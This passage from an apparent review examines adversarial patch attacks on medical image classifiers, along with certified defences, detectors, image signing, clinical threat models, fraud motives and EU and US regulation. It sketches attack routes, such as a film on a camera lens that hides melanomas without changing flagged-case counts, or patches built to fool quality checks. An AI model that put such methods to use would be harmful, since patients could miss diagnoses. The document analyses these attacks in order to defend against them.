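Chest X-ray models often report several findings at once, which PatchCleanser can't handle directly. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob et al., 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence to each. Jacob et al. tested the method on everyday photographs containing several kinds of object. It could be applied to X-rays, but each question would default to "no", so small findings would pose the same difficulty as before.

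PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image with a known label, which a test set provides. A hospital doesn't know the correct label for a patient's new scan or whether the scan is clean. Checking whether the model gives the same answer with every mask as it does without one doesn't work on an image that already carries a successful patch, because the mask that removes the patch changes the answer. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using up to four masks at a time. It checks for signs that an image is clean, has one patch or has more, and applies a different test in each case. On ImageNet, it recovered and certified the right answer for 35.1% of images with a patch 16 pixels wide.

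This is closer to what a clinic would need, but a small lesion may be even more of a problem here. If the answer for a diseased scan changes to "healthy" under one mask and stays "healthy" under all further masks, the results look the same as those for a healthy scan with a patch on it, so the program could return "healthy" along with a certificate.

### Filtering before the vote

Filtered-ViT, the 2025 model by Khanal and colleagues, adds a filter to derandomised smoothing. The filter replaces each pixel with a kind of median of its neighbourhood, the colour closest overall to the colours around it. Neighbours count for more if they are near, similar in colour or in an area of high transformer attention. The filter uses windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and favours whichever fits the local image best. A vision transformer then classifies the partial images, and the model combines the results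 by vote.

The filter can't erase a patch that covers 1% of a 224-pixel image. Such a patch is about 22 pixels wide, so a 7-pixel window near its centre contains only patch. The filter can smooth away fine detail that the pattern depends on, but an attacker who knew about the filter could try to compute a coarser pattern. Khanal and colleagues don't describe such an attack. They used the method that Karmon and colleagues developed for small patches away from the main object.

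With four patches of 1% each on ImageNet photographs, Filtered-ViT had a reported "clean" accuracy of 79.8% and "robust" accuracy of 46.3%. Smoothed-ViT, the closest earlier model, had 63.3% and 31.2%. Filtered-ViT's robust accuracy was lower, at 36.7%, with a single patch of 4%.

The figures of 79.8% and 46.3% may not be accuracy before and after an attack. The paper defines clean accuracy as accuracy on unaltered images, yet its value falls from 85.1% in the test with one 1% patch to 67.5% in the test with one 4% patch. An unaltered image has no patch, so either the researchers adjusted the model for each test or something else affected the figure. The formula for robust accuracy requires the correct class to win by the margin that a certificate needs, so the model may have been right under attack more often than 46.3% of the time.

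It is doubtful that the certificate still holds after filtering. A 7-pixel window spreads the patch's influence by 3 pixels on each side, so a 32-pixel patch would affect 56 bands instead of 50, and the vote of 165 to 59 would no longer be safe. The attention weights are a bigger problem because, if they depend on the whole image, as they normally do, a patch in one corner could change how the filter treats pixels in every band.

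Khanal and colleagues may also have made the test easier by putting the patches in the corners. If the model votes by vertical bands 19 pixels wide that wrap around the edge, four such corner patches touch only 62 of the 224 bands, because the upper and lower patches share columns and the left and right edges meet. Four patches spread across the width could touch 160. The winning class would then need a lead of more than 320 votes, which is impossible with 224 bands.

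### What the radiograph study measured

Filtered-ViT seems to be one of very few patch defences shown to work on medical images. However, the study presents only two medical images, a chest X-ray and a brain scan, and neither has an optimised patch.

In the X-ray, a pacemaker lies over the upper part of the left lung. An ordinary vision transformer trained on ChestX-ray14 mistook it for a lung mass in 74% of "trials", and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. The brain MRI has a dark spot caused by a magnetic disturbance. The ordinary model wrongly reported small bleeds in 85% of "cases", and Filtered-ViT did so in 58%.

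Khanal and colleagues don't define a trial. A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, so the percentages could refer to repeated training runs, to votes from parts of one image or to a larger set of similar scans. Without knowing which, readers can't judge how reliable the improvement is.

The study also does not test whether the model still detects real masses and bleeds after filtering. A small bleed in the brain looks like a small dark spot, so a filter that suppresses artefacts of that kind may also suppress real bleeds. The paper says the filter preserves diagnostic detail but gives no detection rate for genuine findings. A fair test would add optimised patches to scans with and without disease and report how many lesions of each size the model still finds.

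### Training on patched images

In adversarial training, developers put patches on the training images and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the patches. Rao, Stutz and Schiele did this in 2020, moving the patches to the most damaging positions. *Segment and Recover*, a paper on protecting object detectors, calls the results of adversarial training against patches promising, but adds that the method at least doubles the computation needed for training and works best when the training patches resemble the attacker's. Xiang and colleagues point out that it also offers no guarantee.

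In medicine, this approach has the advantage of not limiting the influence of every small region, so the network can in principle learn to ignore bright computed patterns and still respond to a small nodule. Developers would have to keep the training patches off lesions, or they would again be teaching the network to find disease in images where none is visible.

### Detecting altered images

Another option is to leave the diagnostic model alone and add a second program that looks for signs of an attack. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that simple detectors could tell attacked eye, chest and skin images from clean ones with an AUROC of over 0.98. The detectors use the network's internal activity, for example by measuring how far the activity produced by an image is from that produced by training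 images in the same class.

Ma and colleagues tested only faint changes to the whole image. They think these are easy to detect because they alter large areas outside the lesion, which produces unusual values inside the model. This explanation doesn't apply to patches, since a patch needn't change anything outside its own area. A large patch might still be detectable for other reasons, but this would need testing.

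The same gap affects the detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026). The detector adds weak random noise to an image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The noise disrupts a faint adversarial change but has little effect on a clean image. Averaged over chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. A patch would probably be harder to catch, because it can change pixels by far more than the noise does.

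Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one scan in 10,000 were attacked, the detector would probably flag it, but it would also flag about 300 scans that had not been attacked.

An attacker who knows about a defence is also much harder to stop. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) showed that such an attacker could evade all five published medical defences they examined. They recommend improving the security of hospital systems and digitally signing image files instead. The five defences don't appear to include Ma and colleagues' detector, and the attacks used faint changes to images rather than patches. Still, a high detection rate against attackers who don't account for the detector is weak evidence of security. Ghosh and colleagues also found, in tests on vision-language models, that generic input cleaning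 did not stop their attack on the backgrounds of scans.

Some newer detectors target patches directly. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains ordinary classifiers on the output of standard image networks and tests them on patches that were not in the training data. This is the right test for a defender who can't know the attacker's pattern, but it was run only on ImageNet models.

Certified protection also exists for medical models, but against small changes rather than patches. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, adapt such models to stay accurate under random noise, so that smoothing can guarantee their answers against these changes. These guarantees usually limit the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing every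 pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image by 0.02 gives a size of about 4.5. A 32 × 32 patch that changes its pixels by 0.5 gives 16, so a guarantee that only just covered the first change would not cover the patch.

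## Who could place a patch in a clinic and which safeguards would notice it

After breaking five published defences, Levy and colleagues advised hospitals to secure their networks and digitally sign their image files. Both measures make it much harder to add a patch to a stored scan, but they don't help if the patch is on the patient's skin or the camera lens, because the camera then records it as part of a genuine picture. Whether anyone notices such a patch depends mostly on the people who take the pictures and look after the equipment, and on whether a clinician reads the image.

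### From the patient to the report

In a hospital, a technician positions the patient, and the camera or detector records the image as a file, usually in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The device sends the file to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS) for storage. Diagnostic software reads a copy, and a doctor opens the image on a workstation and writes the report. With a phone app, all of this happens on one device, and the patient may be the only person present.

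Levy and colleagues describe three ways into a PACS: over the internet, over the hospital's Wi-Fi, or by physically reaching the equipment. Where intruders get in determines which scans they can alter. The table also lists the entry points outside the computer system.

| Where the patch enters | Who has access | Examinations affected | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's body | the patient, or whoever prepares the patient | one patient's | the person taking the picture; a second picture without the object |
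| Lens or detector | clinic staff, cleaners, repair engineers; the owner of a phone | all those on that device until someone removes the patch | inspection; a picture of a blank card; comparison with another device |
| File leaving a scanner | an intruder or insider on the network | new images from that scanner | a signature check |
| Archive | an intruder or insider with access to storage | potentially all | a signature check |
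| Doctor's screen | anyone who controls the workstation | those that doctor reads | comparison with the archived file |

Someone who alters only the picture on a doctor's screen can mislead the doctor but not the software, which reads the image file. The exception is an app that photographs a screen, as in the camera-sticker study.

The attacker also needs a pattern that works on the clinic's model. In 2023, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has access to a particular hospital's model and data. Only five of the 16 chest X-ray studies they reviewed had tested an attacker with less than full access. Levy and colleagues warn, however, that an attacker may be able to buy a commercial product and extract the model from it. Both can be right, because a product on sale to any clinic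 is much easier to obtain and study than a model that one hospital built for itself.

### What a signature protects

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image gives a different code. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested in *Science* in 2019 storing an image's hash at the moment of capture. An investigator could later compare it with the hash of the file that the software received.

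If an intruder can replace both the image and the stored hash, comparing the hashes won't reveal the change. A digital signature solves this problem. The scanner encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. Any workstation or diagnostic program can then decrypt the result with the matching public key and compare it with a fresh hash of the file. Levy and colleagues point out that the DICOM standard already has a field for signatures and that some scanners can create them. Hospitals would also have to check the signatures before each analysis.

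A digital signature can cover a file's metadata as well as its pixels. It would expose a false tumour that an intruder added to a CT scan after capture, or the word "benign" if someone later added it to the metadata.

It can't expose a change to the scene. Suppose a camera turns a scene s into a file C(s) and signs it. When the diagnostic program receives a file f, the signature allows it to check only whether

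hash(f) = hash(C(s))

If an intruder edits the image file, it no longer matches what the camera recorded, and the signature check fails. But if someone puts a sticker on the patient before the picture is taken, the camera records and signs an image that includes the sticker, so the check passes. A film on the lens also passes, although it changes the camera instead of the scene.

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues imagined an ophthalmologist who attaches a universal patch to the lens of a retinal camera, so that another organisation's software reports disease in every patient. The ophthalmologist never touches the computer system, and hashing images at capture would not detect the patch.

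The researchers didn't build this attack, and the optics would make it difficult. Their patches were sharp discs pasted into image files. A lens would blur them, so the ophthalmologist would need something closer to a camera sticker, a film placed on the lens. A retinal camera also shines light into the eye through its front lens, so a film there might cause obvious reflections. The argument about hashing still holds, because it applies to any change made before capture.

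Signatures have practical problems too. Compressing or cropping an image changes its hash, so ordinary processing would set off false alarms unless each program signed its own output. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that five vendors of electronic health records held about half of the US market, that hundreds of others shared the rest, and that they had no common method of authentication. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013, most were still using a 1978 edition of the international disease codes, although a new edition had come out in 1990.

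A clinic could photograph a plain card with each camera every morning, because spots from a film would stand out against it. Software could also look for spots by averaging many pictures, because a film leaves them in the same places while moles and blood vessels vary. Suppose the brightness at one pixel varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging 200 pictures reduces this to 0.2 ÷ √200, or about 0.014. A spot that darkens each picture by 0.06 would be about four times this remaining variation. Dust and uneven lighting also stay in place, so the software would need to compare the new average with an older one, which adds some noise. These checks follow from how the films work, but they would need testing in a clinic.

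### A film that stays on the lens

A mark on the skin affects one patient, but a film keeps working until someone removes it. Suppose a clinic uses an app for 200 skin checks a week, and 2% of the patients, or four a week, have a melanoma. In the test with pictures on a monitor, DermoApp got 33% of melanoma images wrong without a film and 83% with one. At those rates, the film would raise the number of missed melanomas from about 1.3 to 3.3 a week, which adds up to about 26 more in three months.

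The 200 checks and the 2% are invented for this example. The error rates may differ on real skin, and plain plastic on the lens may cause part of the increase. The calculation also assumes that the app judges each patient once and that nobody else examines the mole. A dermatologist who examined it might catch many of the missed cancers.

The clinic might not detect the film by counting the patients the app flags. If the app also flagged 20% of the 196 patients without melanoma, it would flag about 42 people a week without the film and 40 with it. Chance would make the weekly total vary by about six in either direction, so nobody would notice a drop of two. If the film also suppressed false alarms, the drop would be larger and easier to see.

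The number of flagged patients with biopsy-confirmed melanoma is a better signal. A film would reduce the expected number over four weeks from about 11 to about 3. Without a film, a count of three or fewer would occur by chance in less than 1% of four-week periods. However, biopsy results take time to arrive, and after four weeks the film would already have hidden about eight cancers.

### Who might have a reason

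Finlayson and colleagues based their scenarios largely on the US health system, where many doctors earn a fee for each procedure. They cite a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might refuse to pay for surgery until a classifier confirmed the diagnosis, which would give a dishonest doctor a reason to fool the classifier.

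Insurers could have the opposite incentive. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could save money by altering images of mild disease so that the software found none.

If regulators let software judge whether a tumour had shrunk, a drug company might be tempted to alter the scans taken after treatment to make its drug look effective. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median revenue of a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

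Levy and colleagues add motives for patients and outsiders. A patient might fake a brain lesion to support an insurance claim, or make a fracture look slightly worse to get treatment sooner. A criminal might tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand a ransom. Others might want to take revenge on a particular person or cause political turmoil.

Some people might even manipulate an algorithm to help a patient. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects an insurer's algorithm to refuse it. The doctor adds phrases to the medical record that make the algorithm approve the prescription.

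A patch is a poor tool for many of these schemes. Insurers and drug companies would be working with image files, where a faint change to the whole picture attracts less attention than a patch. A patch is more useful to someone who controls the scene but can't alter the file, such as a patient, or a doctor whose camera sends pictures directly to an insurer. However, it leaves evidence in every picture, even after someone has peeled off the sticker.

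### Simpler fraud

Most people who want to cheat an insurer can do it without fooling an image classifier. *Towards a Secure Technology-Driven Architecture for Smart Health Insurance Systems* describes providers who charge twice for the same service, charge for services they never provided, or bill separately for each step of one procedure. In an example from *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a nurse billed for an office visit when the patient had only come for a tetanus booster.

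If an insurer demands a picture as proof, a fraudster can send one of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues say software could catch this. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new picture with older ones of the same patient and search its records for the same anatomy under another name. An adversarial change to the patient's own picture can leave the identifying features intact, so the picture would pass both checks. In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues expect doctors to swap pictures at first and turn to adversarial images once insurers check identities.

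This is a good answer to the objection about swapped pictures, but it doesn't show that adversarial fraud is likely. The answer applies only where an insurer requires an image, lets a classifier decide and checks the patient's identity. Someone who bills for an office visit that never happened avoids all three conditions.

A dishonest doctor might also be able to change a classifier's answer without a patch. According to the 2019 article, turning an image to a specific angle can be enough, and a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. The doctor could take several photographs and submit the most profitable one, leaving no foreign object in the picture. This would probably work best for borderline moles, where experts disagree about the diagnosis and a wrong answer is hard to prove. Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to choose such cases for the same reason.

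In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, likewise reported that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Both statements are more than seven years old, and they aren't independent, because two of the centre's members co-wrote the Finlayson article. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary wrong diagnosis.

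Intruders do get into medical systems and reach the data in them. Levy and colleagues cite breaches that more than 500 healthcare organisations reported in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. These breaches are not evidence that anyone has altered an image to change a diagnosis.

### Whether a clinician would see a patch

A common argument is that a visible patch poses little threat because a doctor would notice it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that people can easily see patches on radiological images, and *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) describes sticker-like patches as often obvious. Both claims are plausible, but neither team tested its claim.

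Zhou and colleagues tested whether radiologists could recognise mammograms altered by generative adversarial networks, the technique behind the false CT tumours. One generator added cancerous tissue to normal mammograms, and another removed it from mammograms that showed cancer. The changes caused a diagnostic model to misclassify 251 of the 363 images it had first classified correctly (69.1%). It misclassified 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

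Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and labeled each one real, not real or impossible to judge. They studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, before judging 440 new images, half of them altered. The table gives the share they identified correctly.

| Reader's experience | Altered images, before training | Altered images, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
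|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Experience made little obvious difference. The radiologist with 14 years in the field recognised the fewest, and the one with seven years recognised the most.

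Zhou and colleagues conclude that training made the more experienced readers better at recognising altered images and somewhat worse at recognising real ones. A reader can recognise more fakes just by calling more images fake, so it helps to add the success rates for the two kinds of image. Someone who guesses will total about 100%, however often they answer "fake". By this measure, only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved, from 135% to 148%. The reader with 13 years of experience scored 116% before training and 114% afterwards, so she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the images apart. The average for all five readers went from 129% to 127%.

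The study can't show how often doctors would overlook a patch. Its generators changed the anatomy in ways meant to look natural, whereas an optimised patch is usually a bright pattern that doesn't resemble tissue. The readers also knew their task was to judge whether images were real, and half of the images were fake. In normal work, radiologists look for disease and have little reason to expect an attack.

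A doctor may also notice a patch without suspecting that it has changed the software's answer. A radiologist would probably question a bright disc in the middle of a chest X-ray, but rulers, ink and coloured stickers are common in skin photographs, such as those in the ISIC archive. A film on a lens may look like dirt.

A better test would slip test images into a normal reading session without telling the doctors. Some images would have an optimised patch, some a plain sticker of the same size and some no mark. Researchers would record each diagnosis and whether anyone asked for a new picture. Ideally, half of the doctors would see the software's answer first. Zhou and colleagues argue that a doctor can catch an attack with faint noise because the software's answer won't match the visible anatomy. A patch should cause the same mismatch, but doctors may be less likely to notice it if they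 already know the software's answer.

### When software reports without a clinician

On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first authorisation of an image-reading program that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. The program looks for diabetic eye disease, and the FDA has since authorised other autonomous systems for the same purpose. In Europe, the company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for software that reports, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays it classifies as normal.

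The person taking the picture would probably see a sticker on a patient's skin but could easily miss a film on the lens. Software may also check the quality of a picture before making a diagnosis and reject one that is too blurred. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker might design a patch that fools both the quality check and the diagnostic model. Levy and colleagues defeated two medical detectors in a similar way, by designing changes that fooled the detector and the diagnostic model together.

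Clinics are more likely to catch a false positive than a false negative. In eye screening, a positive result normally sends the patient to a specialist, who can see that the retina is healthy. If a patch makes a diseased eye look healthy, the patient goes home and nobody checks the result. Software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own has the same weakness, because a radiologist reads only the remaining X-rays. In the 2018 scenario, even a false positive could go uncaught, because the dishonest ophthalmologist who put the patch on the camera may also be the specialist who sees the patient.

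A clinic could restore some oversight by having a clinician read a random sample of the images that the software has cleared. If the software cleared 200 images a week, a 5% sample would contain ten. A patch on one patient would have a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. A film on the clinic's only camera could harm many more patients, but it would affect all ten images, giving the clinic many more chances to find it.

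### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples. Article 15, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to include measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording is broad enough to include a patch on a lens as well as an edited file.

The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That phrase fits an intruder, but it less clearly covers an ophthalmologist who tampers with a camera they are allowed to use. A separate paragraph calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. This could apply to ordinary ink and stickers.

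Article 15 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include tests with physical patches, but it doesn't prescribe these or any other specific attack tests. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research so that future standards can be more precise.

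The requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed the timetable. The law firm Freshfields gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

Even then, a high-risk system already on the market before its rules apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit particular requirements if existing product law gives equivalent protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), written in May while the deal was provisional, reported that negotiators had agreed on such a mechanism for medical devices. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the two sets of rules fit together by 1 August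 2027.

In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which listed inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats manufacturers should consider. In the draft, the FDA didn't specifically ask for tests with physical patches. Such guidance isn't binding, and the FDA can revise a draft before adopting it.

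Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the US could build on its existing rules for clinical laboratories, which already govern how staff handle samples. But they were wary of acting too early, because detailed rules based on a mistaken idea of how attacks will happen could slow down useful software and leave it unprepared for other threats. Waiting is also risky, because hospitals take years to update their systems. A requirement to inspect lenses and photograph a blank card would avoid much of this dilemma. It would need no new software, and it would also find dirt and scratches that can spoil a picture without any attack.
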